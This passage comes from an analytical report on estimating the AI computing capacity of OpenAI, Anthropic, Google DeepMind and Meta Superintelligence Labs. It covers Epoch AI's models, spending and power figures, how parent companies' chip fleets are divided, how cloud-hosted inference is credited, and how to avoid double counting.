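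About 68% of Anthropic's 2025 spending therefore came in the second half of the year. OpenAI's spending was also rising fast, and smooth growth at its reported pace would put about 61% of its 2025 spending in the second half, so the difference between the companies is modest.

Year-end spending rates lead to the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the cost for the first half of 2026, and subtracting the second quarter leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. So Anthropic was probably spending between $10 billion and $13.5 billion a year at the end of 2025, and $12 billion is a reasonable middle figure. OpenAI's rate was perhaps $24 billion to $27 billion, depending on whether its growth in 2025 or its planned growth in 2026 is the better guide. Using the middle figure, Anthropic's rate was 44–49% of OpenAI's,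 well short of 74%.

Power efficiency explains even less of the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals. In Epoch AI's model, Anthropic's fleet supplied about 865 H100e per megawatt and OpenAI's about 892, a difference of 3%. Anthropic's estimated total in H100e is 68% of OpenAI's.

Cheaper chips could account for most of the remaining gap. If both of Epoch AI's totals are right, OpenAI was paying about $1.60 to $1.80 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about $1.15. That is a large difference, but Trainium and TPUs cost less than Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200, which has similar speed, though the supplier may keep part of that saving.

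The last explanation, a mismatch in what the figures count, would fit the companies' spending but seems to leave too little power for the chips Anthropic rented elsewhere. If OpenAI's 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic was facility power, then at Abilene's ratio of facility to IT power, Anthropic would have had only about 1.0 GW of IT power, or 865,000 H100e. That is half of OpenAI's total, close to the ratio of their spending. But the Indiana and Mississippi campuses together needed about 865 MW. If Anthropic had nearly all of both, only about 135 MW would remain for all the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere.

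Applying the spending method to Anthropic at the end of 2025 gives a lower total than Epoch AI's 1.19 million H100e. At $1.34 an hour, the middle price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts, $12 billion a year would rent about 1.02 million H100e. At the $1.95 Epoch AI used for 2024, it would rent about 700,000. The true rental bill may be smaller than $12 billion, because "compute and infrastructure" could include other costs. A total of around 1 million would fit both kinds of evidence better than 1.19 million, and it is well within Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI (2026) last updated the dataset on September 9, before the prospectus was public, so its estimate doesn't reflect these figures.

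### Newer figures from 2026

Most of the capacity figures that have appeared since then are forecasts. In the April memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 3–4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7–8 GW a year later. Epoch AI cites other forecasts that put both companies at 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. The chip mix adds to the uncertainty. Three gigawatts at Anthropic's 2025 efficiency would be about 2.6 million H100e, while six gigawatts at Abilene's efficiency would be 7.4 million, a range too wide to be of much use as an estimate of Anthropic's current compute.

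OpenAI also told investors that it had identified more than 8 GW of capacity and planned to have 30 GW by 2030. "Identified" capacity may include unfinished sites, so it doesn't belong in the same series as the 1.9 GW for 2025.

Anthropic's 2026 spending figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic's prospectus reports what it spent through June, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, about three times its 2025 bill. But a single average price no longer fits Anthropic's contracts. If the estimate of Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is right, the SpaceX lease costs about $3.30 per H100e-hour, nearly three times the $1.15 implied for Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic's second-quarter spending comes to about $22 billion a year, enough to rent 2.2 million H100e at the lower price or under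 800,000 at the higher one.

A tracker would do better to estimate the SpaceX chips from the contract and apply a lower price to the rest of the bill. It would also need to account for when full payments to SpaceX began. Anthropic's compute costs rose by about $2.2 billion between the first and second quarters, but two full months of SpaceX payments would have cost $2.5 billion. Anthropic therefore probably paid less than the full rate at first, so subtracting $2.5 billion from the second-quarter bill would leave too little for its other suppliers.

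The formula should exclude Anthropic's future commitments, which Forlini puts at $542 billion to $567 billion, because much of that money is for capacity that will open years from now.

Even current costs will become harder to convert into chip counts as Anthropic changes how it obtains compute. Under its Anthropic Direct program, it leases chips and has partners run them in dedicated data centers. A cloud company's hourly price includes the building, power, staff and profit, while a chip lease may cover only the hardware. Dividing the lease payments by a cloud price would then undercount the chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first of these data centers opened in 2026, so the problem should have little effect on the 2025 estimates.

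## Dividing a company's fleet between its AI lab and everything else

Power and spending figures can be used to estimate OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute because those companies rent nearly all of it. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get most of theirs from their parent companies, which don't publish power or spending figures for the labs. Epoch AI therefore starts with all the chips the parent owns, removes those that aren't running yet, and estimates the lab's share of the rest.

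Crediting the whole fleet to the lab would greatly overstate its compute, because Google and Meta both run other products on their chips and Google also rents some out. Giving DeepMind all of Google's roughly 5 million H100e would credit it with almost three times OpenAI's compute, and would count the chips Anthropic rents from Google under both labs. SpaceX also divides its fleet, but its rental contracts give chip counts or prices that a tracker can use to subtract the rented chips. Google and Meta disclose far less about how they divide their chips internally.

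### Converting owned chips to running ones

To remove chips that Google and Meta have bought but aren't yet running, Epoch AI assumes the same installation delay as for OpenAI's chips, half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of about one quarter. It then calculates:

running share = chips owned one delay earlier ÷ chips owned now

When a fleet is growing fast, a short delay between acquiring chips and running them means that many are not yet in use. Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later. If growth was steady, Google owned about 72% of its year-end fleet one quarter earlier. A company growing 30% a year would have owned 94%. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 69% of Google's fleet, or about 3.42 million H100e, was running at the end of 2025. A delay of about half a quarter would make that about 4.3 million, and a delay of two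 quarters about 2.7 million.

There is little direct evidence for the delay. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. But a chip maker may record a sale when the chip reaches a server manufacturer, before CoreWeave receives the hardware, so the total delay can be longer. Technical faults add to it. Many of Nvidia's GB200 systems reportedly sat idle for months in early 2025 because their racks overheated.

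CoreWeave is also an imperfect guide to Google because it runs Nvidia chips, while about three-quarters of Google's fleet is TPUs. Google designs its TPUs and builds most of its own data centers, which should make it easier to have buildings ready when chips arrive. At a March 2026 conference, Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent Alphabet, said the company tries to avoid leaving chips in a warehouse for months while it finishes a data center (Alphabet, 2026). This favors assuming a shorter delay, though she was describing a goal and didn't say how long the delay actually is.

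Using one delay for every chip creates another error. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. Suppose a company's total purchases triple in a year, from 1 million chips to 3 million. A uniform one-year delay would put 1 million chips in operation at the end of that year. Under Epoch's split, a third of the 2 million new chips would also be running, for a total of about 1.67 million. Real delays surely vary less than that, but when a fleet is growing, a tracker who applies the typical delay to every chip will tend to count too few running chips.

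Even Epoch AI's own estimates of Google's running fleet differ. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the fleet at around 4 million H100e, using a one-quarter delay. Its September model gives 3.42 million with nearly the same middle delay. The gap of more than half a million H100e is almost as large as SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the time. The September figure is the better one to cite because it comes from a documented model.

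### Google DeepMind's share

Google divides its AI compute between Google Cloud and the rest of the company, and DeepMind's models use some of each. The Cloud half includes Gemini when businesses use it through Google's programming interface or enterprise subscriptions. The other half includes DeepMind's research and training, as well as the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search. Epoch AI's formula adds the two parts:

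DeepMind's compute = running fleet × [*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*]

Here, *c* is Cloud's share of Google's AI compute, *a* is DeepMind's share of Cloud's part, and *b* is its share of the remainder. With the middle values:

3.42 million × [(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57)] = 3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The median of Epoch AI's simulations is 1.58 million, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

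| Input | Middle value | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | Estimated purchases |
| Share that is running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed installation delay |
| Cloud's share | 50% | 45–55% | Statements by Alphabet's finance chief |
| DeepMind's share of Cloud's part | 35% | 20–61% | Guess, limited by comparison with rivals |
| DeepMind's share of the remainder | 57% | 40–81% | Guess, informed by research spending |

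Only Cloud's share comes from the company, and the 2025 figure is uncertain. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said she expected "just over half" of its machine-learning compute to go to Cloud in 2026. For 2025, Epoch AI relies on a news article citing her remarks at a Morgan Stanley conference. At the bank's March 2026 conference, she gave almost the same share, but for 2026. The article may have attached her figure to the wrong year, or she may have said much the same thing in 2025. She also didn't specify whether she was measuring chips, power or money.

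Uncertainty about Cloud's share has little effect on the result. DeepMind's total share would be 48% if Cloud had 40% of Google's compute, and 44% if Cloud had 60%. The two guesses matter much more. For example, raising DeepMind's share of the non-Cloud part from 57% to 80% adds about 390,000 H100e.

Epoch AI sets an upper limit on DeepMind's share of Google Cloud's compute by comparing Google with its rivals. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first among suppliers of AI to businesses, followed by OpenAI and then Google. Anthropic probably had less than 1 million H100e serving all its customers at the end of 2025, so business use of Gemini probably took less than that. Cloud had about 1.7 million H100e in this model, so DeepMind's share would be below roughly 60%. Epoch AI thinks it was probably below half. The comparison does little to show whether the share was 20% or 40%.

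For the non-Cloud part, the main evidence is Alphabet's expense line for "Alphabet-level activities", which totaled $16.76 billion in 2025 and mostly covers shared AI research. After allowing for growth and for the legal, philanthropic and other costs in that line, Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet was spending $15–20 billion a year on AI research by December. If half of that paid for compute at a cost to Google of $1 per H100e-hour, it would cover between 860,000 and 1.14 million H100e. Google's cost is probably lower, because it uses its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. For comparison, OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute, and used around 900,000 H100e for that work.

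A research fleet of about 1 million H100e would be slightly more than the 57% of non-Cloud compute attributed to DeepMind in Epoch AI's model, even before counting chips for the Gemini app or AI summaries in Search. If those products used another 200,000 H100e, DeepMind would have about 70% of non-Cloud compute and 1.8 million H100e overall, or 53% of Google's total. Epoch AI thinks the 1 million figure may be too high, since Google might spend well under half of its research budget on compute. Google also uses chips for many other purposes, including advertising, maps, translation and self-driving cars. Still, the spending evidence leans toward DeepMind having somewhat more than 46% of Google's total.

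Epoch AI considers anything from one-third to two-thirds plausible. The table reruns the estimate at those shares with different delays, in millions of H100e.

| DeepMind's share | Delay of two quarters | Middle estimate | Delay of half a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.91 | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| 46% | 1.26 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Two-thirds | 1.83 | 2.28 | 2.89 |

If we assume the middle value for installation delay, DeepMind could have slightly less compute than Anthropic or considerably more than OpenAI, depending only on how Google divides its chips. Changing the assumed delay alone moves the estimate by more than 700,000 H100e, so better evidence about installation times would help almost as much as another disclosure about allocation.

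Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2024, 420,000 H100e, is weaker still. Google gave no Cloud split for that year, so Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind had between a quarter and three-quarters of the running fleet, with a median of 44%, and called this a "fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's estimated compute nearly quadrupled in 2025 because Google's fleet grew. The assumed share hardly changed, so the increase is not evidence that Google shifted chips toward its lab.

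### The conflict with SemiAnalysis

According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch presumes that this figure includes research. SemiAnalysis notes that Google Cloud's profit margins exclude DeepMind's training costs, so the training should come out of the non-Cloud share. If Cloud had 50% of Google's compute and DeepMind training had 40%, only 10% would remain for the Gemini app, AI summaries, advertising, YouTube and everything else.

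That seems too little, because it would be about 340,000 H100e for all of Google's consumer products, and Meta probably used more than twice that for recommendations and advertising alone. The 40% would also imply a higher total for DeepMind than Epoch AI's, by a wide margin. Adding the estimated 17.5% of Google's compute that runs Gemini for Cloud customers gives at least 57.5%, or 1.97 million H100e, before counting consumer use.

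The two estimates may measure different things. SemiAnalysis could be using another date or counting training for products outside DeepMind, and Ashkenazi's half could refer to spending, which may not match computing power. Alphabet's research spending doesn't settle the question either, because the comparison depends on the assumed hourly cost. Forty percent of the running fleet is 1.37 million H100e. At $1 per H100e per hour, that would cost $12 billion a year, or 60–80% of the estimated AI research budget. At 70 cents, it would cost about $8.4 billion, which is much easier to believe.

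A tracker can't average the two estimates, because the SemiAnalysis estimate covers training and Epoch AI's also covers inference. It would be better to keep Epoch AI's range and treat the SemiAnalysis figure as a reason to take the upper half of that range seriously.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, about four-fifths of it from Nvidia and the rest from AMD. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Meta designs itself because Meta makes relatively few. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of the fleet, or 1.72 million H100e, was running. The installation delay has a slightly smaller effect than at Google because Meta's fleet grew less quickly.

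Epoch AI attributes about 52% of those chips, or 892,000 H100e, to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds 91,000 for chips that Meta rents. These figures sum to 983,000, but the published median is 996,000 because the median of a simulated total needn't equal the sum of its components' medians. The 90% interval, 606,000 to 1.64 million, mostly reflects uncertainty about the 52% share.

Meta has never published how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of the company. In early 2025 it said that most of the year's capital spending would go to its core business. The lab could still have got more than half of the chips, because core-business spending also includes things other than AI, so the statement is compatible with almost any split. For example, if 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, the core business could have taken all of the 30% that wasn't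 for AI, plus 21% for recommendation systems. Those systems would then account for only 30% of the AI spending (21 ÷ 70), leaving 70% for the lab.

Epoch AI therefore relies on analysts. Some estimated on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommendation systems. SemiAnalysis's model attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab, and surprisingly little of what it added in 2024. The lab's share of the whole fleet also depends on how many of the older chips it had. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's running fleet grew from 562,000 to 1.72 million H100e during 2025. If the lab had a fifth of the older chips and half of the new ones, it would have had about 690,000 H100e, or 40% of the fleet. Adding the rented chips gives roughly 780,000.

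Other evidence suggests that a fifth is too low for 2024. Meta announced that it would train its leading models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which alone was 18% of the running fleet, and it had other clusters for the same kind of work. Mark Zuckerberg also promised in 2025 that the lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute". But he gave no chip count, and the largest training run that Meta disclosed that year used only 32,000 H100s. A split near one-half is a reasonable central guess, though Epoch AI acknowledges that it is rough.

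The rented chips are a small part of the estimate for 2025, but ownership alone is an increasingly poor guide to Meta's compute. Besides its contract with CoreWeave, Meta reportedly agreed to pay Google $10 billion over six years, Oracle about $20 billion over an unspecified period, and the neocloud Nebius $3 billion over five years. If the Oracle contract also lasts six years, the four deals are worth $7–8 billion a year. At Epoch AI's middle price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, $7.5 billion a year would rent about 640,000 H100e.

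Meta probably had little of its contracted rental capacity available by December 2025. Epoch AI allows a 25% chance that it had none, and otherwise assumes spending of $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. It credits all the rented chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs "for simplicity". This simplification has little effect while Meta rents few chips, but Meta could use them for recommendations or to free its own chips for the lab. Once the contracts are running at full scale, a tracker should apply an estimated split to the whole fleet, owned and rented.

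Meta may also start renting out some of its own chips in 2026. A tracker would then have to subtract those chips from Meta's fleet before dividing it. The chips Meta rents from Google are already counted in Google's owned total and Google Cloud's half, so they should be listed with Google as owner and Meta as user.

### Where frontier AI ends

Epoch AI counts basic AI research along with frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), but acknowledges that the line between these and a parent company's core business is unclear. For example, some of Meta's recommendation systems are large transformers, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. Neither the hardware nor the type of model is enough to distinguish AI research from the core business.

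Google's advertising business makes the boundary even less clear. Alphabet says that over the past two years it has launched Gemini models in its advertising systems almost once a month, to match ads to what people search for. Epoch AI credits DeepMind with inference of the models it produced but excludes advertising systems, so the chips that run Gemini for ads fall under both rules. If those chips made up a tenth of Google's non-Cloud compute, including or excluding them would change DeepMind's total by about 170,000 H100e.

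A tracker could count every chip that runs Gemini. This would measure how widely Google uses DeepMind's work, but the total would include chips that Google couldn't take away from search and advertising without harming its main business. Counting chips by purpose, and excluding those that run Gemini to rank ads, gives a better idea of how much compute the lab could redirect to research, but it requires internal records that Google doesn't publish.

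The boundary also affects comparisons with OpenAI. Epoch AI bases its total for OpenAI on the whole company's power capacity, so it includes image and video generation and all of OpenAI's other work. A strict definition of frontier AI for Google and Meta would therefore make their labs look smaller relative to OpenAI than they are. The most comparable figure for Google or Meta includes all the work an independent lab would do, such as consumer chatbots and image models, and excludes systems that exist only because the parent company sells advertising.

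### What Google has said since

Reports from 2026 disagree about whether DeepMind's share of Google's compute is growing or shrinking. *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes DeepMind researchers competing for chips that Google is also supplying to Anthropic and Meta. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter from August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argued that Google Cloud had won the internal contest for compute. They estimate that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 through the end of 2027 will be direct sales to Anthropic, in addition to the TPUs Anthropic rents.

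Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a different account in October. In an interview described in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), he said that DeepMind's frontier research gets first call on Google's computing resources, even at the cost of short-term Cloud revenue. He didn't say how much compute it gets. DeepMind could have first call and still be short of compute, because its researchers may want more than Google has left after meeting its existing commitments. Neither account justifies replacing the 46% with a new number.

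Ashkenazi's "just over half" for 2026 is the most useful newer figure, but direct TPU sales make it harder to apply. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter. If Ashkenazi's figure includes chips that Google sells, anyone who applies it to the chips Google still owns will subtract the sold ones twice. Suppose Google obtains 100 chips, assigns 52 to Cloud and sells 20 of those. Cloud then has 32 of the remaining 80 chips, or 40% rather than 52%.

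There are still no comparable estimates for Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs. Epoch AI presumes that these labs use much less compute than DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs because their models appear less advanced, but model quality is weak evidence of fleet size. A tracker shouldn't apply DeepMind's 46% share to them instead. Anthropic probably used about 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, so giving Amazon's own lab another 46% would assign more chips than Amazon had.

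## Deciding who gets credit when a cloud company serves a lab's model

Google owns both the lab that develops Gemini and the cloud that serves it to customers. Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI models through their clouds, but the best known of those models come from other companies. A bank can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through Bedrock, Amazon's service for offering AI models to businesses. It can get OpenAI's models from OpenAI or through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If the bank buys through a cloud company, its requests may run on chips that the model's developer neither owns nor directs.

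Cloud-hosted inference of this kind is too large to ignore. In its May 2026 essay on frontier labs, Epoch AI estimated that the chips running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on cloud companies' services could have accounted for up to about 5% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be roughly 800,000 H100e.

### Who pays, who books the revenue, who could move the chips

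Suppose the bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon. Amazon sends the bill, but Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue. Anthropic then pays Amazon a commission, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* counts among Anthropic's sales and marketing costs. Anthropic also pays for the computing used to answer the bank's requests.

If the bank had spent the $100 on an OpenAI model through Azure in 2025, Microsoft would have paid for the chips and OpenAI would have booked only $20. Today OpenAI would get nothing, because of an amended agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in return, stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling them.

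| Test | Claude through a cloud company | OpenAI models through Microsoft, before 2026 | OpenAI models through Microsoft, since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips? | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Who books the revenue? | Anthropic books all of it | OpenAI booked 20% | OpenAI receives no share |
| Who could move the chips to research? | Unclear | Microsoft | Microsoft |

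Who gets credit for the chips that serve Claude through cloud platforms depends on contract terms that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners have published. If Anthropic reserves a block of Amazon's chips and uses part of it for Bedrock, it could move chips from Bedrock to its researchers. If Amazon instead runs Claude on a shared pool and charges Anthropic for whatever customers use, a drop in demand would free the chips for Amazon.

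Anthropic's prospectus contains mixed evidence. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use, which sounds like reserved blocks. But *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese article on Reuters' reporting about a confidential draft, reports that Anthropic also warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate compute. Neither passage is specifically about Bedrock.

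The revenue test can't settle who gets credit for the compute. Anthropic books the full amount of the sale because it considers itself the "principal", the company that sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. Under American accounting rules, a principal controls the service before the customer receives it, but its supplier can still decide which machines do the work.

### Why Epoch AI treats the two labs differently

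Epoch AI leaves these chips in Anthropic's total because it follows each company's own accounting. This also makes the modeling easier, because Anthropic's reported compute spending probably includes them.

Epoch AI isn't sure whether OpenAI's published figure of 1.9 gigawatts for 2025 includes the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, but thinks it probably doesn't. The exclusion of these machines rests on that judgment, because Epoch AI has not subtracted anything from the figure. If the figure does include them, adding an allowance for Microsoft's chips would count them twice.

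Anthropic's total has a similar problem. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, 1.19 million H100e, is based mainly on OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic, not on spending. OpenAI may have counted Anthropic's compute the way it counts its own and left out the chips that serve Claude to cloud customers. If so, Epoch AI's figure leaves them out too.

Epoch AI has described its Anthropic total both as excluding and as including cloud-hosted inference. In May, it put the total at 1 million H100e or more and wrote that including cloud-hosted inference would add roughly 25%. In its September documentation, it put the total at 1.19 million and treated that compute as already included. Both totals rely on OpenAI's 1.4-gigawatt figure, so the change appears to be mostly in interpretation.

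### How much of Anthropic's compute this is

In September, Epoch AI estimated the size of Anthropic's cloud-hosted inference from what Anthropic pays its cloud partners:

sales through clouds = payments to clouds ÷ the clouds' share of those sales

The payments reportedly came to $360 million in 2025. According to the same report, Anthropic gives the clouds around half of its gross margin on these sales (the revenue left after the cost of running the model). Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40% to 80%, so the clouds would get 20% to 40% of the revenue. Dividing $360 million by those percentages gives sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion.

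Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, near the low end, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Research and training took most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, leaving less than half for inference. Epoch AI concludes that Claude on cloud companies' services used about 10% of Anthropic's compute, or around 119,000 H100e. These shares imply that all of Anthropic's inference took 40–50% of its compute.

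The draft prospectus points to a higher figure. It reports that $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47% of its revenue, came through Amazon and Google. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million for these sales, which is close to Epoch AI's $360 million but only 16% of the sales, less than the lowest share Epoch AI considered. If 47% of inference revenue came through the clouds and inference took 40–50% of compute, cloud-hosted inference used 19–24% of Anthropic's compute, or about 225,000 to 280,000 H100e.

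That calculation assumes that Claude ran on the cloud company's service whenever a cloud company handled the sale. A customer might use its Amazon account to buy a product that Anthropic serves itself, perhaps at a much lower commission. If about half the $2.16 billion came from such sales, Epoch AI's $1 billion could still be right. Free users also make the estimate too high, because they use inference chips without bringing in revenue. Still, Fortune (2026) describes Bedrock as the platform through which Amazon sells Claude to its enterprise customers, so a good part of these sales must be cloud-hosted. The true share is probably between 10% and 24%, and the upper half of that range looks more likely.

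Epoch AI's older estimate may therefore be the better one for Anthropic. The 25% in the May essay is an addition to Anthropic's other compute, so it equals 20% of the combined total (25/125), which agrees well with the prospectus. The 10% in September is already a share of a total that includes the cloud-hosted part.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives total revenue for that half-year as $16.286 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through those marketplaces. At the 2025 rate, their commission would have been about $1.3 billion. Trackers who estimate chips from spending should leave the commission out, because it pays for distribution, not compute. It is part of the $3.17 billion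 that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships.

A claim by OpenAI allows a rough estimate of the compute involved in early 2026. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue, then $30 billion, would be $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have subtracted both the clouds' commission and the cost of the compute. If 48% of the $30 billion came through the clouds, those sales were worth $14.4 billion a year. A 16% commission on them would be $2.3 billion, which leaves $5.7 billion of the $8 billion for compute. That is 25% of Anthropic's compute spending at the second quarter's rate, or 42% at the first quarter's. The cloud-hosted share may well have grown since 2025, but this estimate relies on a competitor's number and a guess about what it included.

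### What Microsoft's chips would add to OpenAI's total

In its September documentation, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft may run OpenAI's models on chips equal to as much as roughly 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting that many chips would add about 435,000 H100e and raise OpenAI's total from 1.74 million to 2.18 million. OpenAI used around half its compute, or about 870,000 H100e, for inference in 2025, so this high estimate implies that Microsoft served OpenAI's models with about half as much compute as OpenAI used for inference.

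The May essay made less cautious estimates, with 25% as the likely addition and 50% as the upper bound. The upper bound would bring OpenAI to 2.61 million H100e. Microsoft would then have needed as much compute to serve OpenAI's models as OpenAI did, which is hard to believe given how many people use ChatGPT. Epoch AI labeled the essay's estimates more tentative than its standard work, so 2.18 million is the better upper figure to cite.

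The table shows how the treatment affects the two labs, assuming that Epoch AI is right about what its totals contain.

| Treatment of cloud-hosted inference | OpenAI, end of 2025 | Anthropic, end of 2025 | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each company's accounting | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Include it for both | Up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 55% or more |
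| Exclude it for both | 1.74 million | 0.90–1.07 million | 52–61% |

Counting cloud-hosted inference for both labs, or for neither, makes Anthropic look smaller next to OpenAI. But if OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic left out Claude's cloud-hosted inference, the published totals already exclude it for both labs, and 68% is a fair comparison. Adding 25% to each total would give 2.18 million for OpenAI and 1.49 million for Anthropic, which is still 68%. The comparison therefore depends more on how OpenAI made its estimate than on which rule Epoch AI adopts.

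### Should a tracker follow the companies' accounts?

Trackers have a power figure from OpenAI that probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, and a spending figure for Anthropic that probably includes the equivalent chips at its cloud providers. There is a strong practical case for leaving this difference in place, because making the figures consistent means adding or subtracting a quantity that is uncertain by a factor of two.

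Whether a lab pays to serve its model also affects how much compute it could redirect to other work. The money Anthropic spends on running Claude for Amazon's customers could in principle rent chips for research. By contrast, OpenAI would gain no compute if every Azure customer stopped using its models, because Microsoft supplies those chips and would keep them. However, money doesn't always get a lab more chips. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing than the cloud companies would supply.

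The main objection to this rule is that it treats similar uses differently. A bank might send the same question to Claude on Bedrock and to an OpenAI model on Azure. The chips running Claude would count toward Anthropic, but those running the OpenAI model would count toward no lab. A new contract could also change the totals without anyone installing or moving a chip. If Microsoft and OpenAI adopted Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's compute would immediately appear to rise by up to a quarter.

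The accounting is also in dispute. 龙 recounts a June Reuters report that OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it follows established standards, and Futurum Group notes that American accounting rules permit both approaches. But even a proper method for reporting revenue can be a poor basis for comparing two labs' chips.

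Following the accounts is reasonable for estimating one lab's total. For a comparison between labs, it is better to show two sets of figures, one that includes cloud-hosted inference for both labs and one that excludes it for both. The tests also need to be applied to each contract separately, because a lab can have different terms with different clouds. For example, Amazon now also offers OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and OpenAI's old arrangement with Microsoft doesn't show who pays for the chips at Amazon.

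### A separate category

Epoch AI says it may track Microsoft's use of OpenAI models as a separate category if it becomes large enough and the data allow. A separate category would be the cleanest solution. The data would list each chip's owner, such as Microsoft, and the developer whose model it runs, but the chip would count toward neither lab's own compute. Readers could include or exclude the category depending on their question. The amended agreement strengthens the case for this approach, because OpenAI no longer earns anything from Microsoft's sales of its models, even though the chips still run them.

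Such a category would need a clear boundary. Microsoft's own Copilot assistants also use OpenAI's models, but their users are buying a Microsoft product. Combining Copilot users with Azure customers who chose an OpenAI model would show how much hardware runs OpenAI's models, but not the demand for those models through the cloud.

The data are likely to improve for Anthropic and get worse for OpenAI. As a listed company, Anthropic would report its finances regularly, and its prospectus already gives the share of revenue that comes through the clouds. Outsiders could once estimate Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models by dividing its payments to OpenAI by 20%. Those payments have stopped, so any estimate for 2026 onward will depend on what Microsoft chooses to disclose.

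## Finding double counts and omissions

The chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models could appear in both companies' totals or in neither. The same is true of any rented chip, and the risk of either error is greatest when someone adds a list of chip owners to a list of developers.

### Adding owners to renters

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about 14.2 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million. Adding the two figures gives 17.1 million, but this double-counts every chip that either lab rents from a hyperscaler.

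Subtracting the whole 2.9 million would be wrong too, because neoclouds own some of the chips the labs rent, and those chips were never part of the 14.2 million. The correct sum is:

combined total = chips the five own + chips the two labs use − chips the labs rent from the five

CoreWeave is the most important neocloud for this count. OpenAI accounted for 20–65% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. If it rented the same share of the 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025, it had 160,000 to 510,000 H100e there. The labs would then have rented 2.4 to 2.8 million H100e from the five hyperscalers, and the combined total would be 14.4 to 14.7 million. Rentals from other neoclouds would raise that total slightly.

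Subtracting 2.9 million from 14.2 million also gives the wrong figure for the compute the hyperscalers had left for themselves and their other customers. The result, 11.3 million H100e, wrongly subtracts CoreWeave's chips, which the hyperscalers never owned. It also includes chips that weren't yet running, and because this error is larger, the figure is too high overall.

### An owner-user table

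A table with a row for each owner and a column for each user prevents these errors, because every chip goes in exactly one cell. Even if Microsoft resells it, a chip that CoreWeave owns and OpenAI uses belongs in CoreWeave's row and OpenAI's column. Two rules keep the table consistent:

sum of an owner's row = that owner's running fleet

sum of a user's column = all the compute that user has

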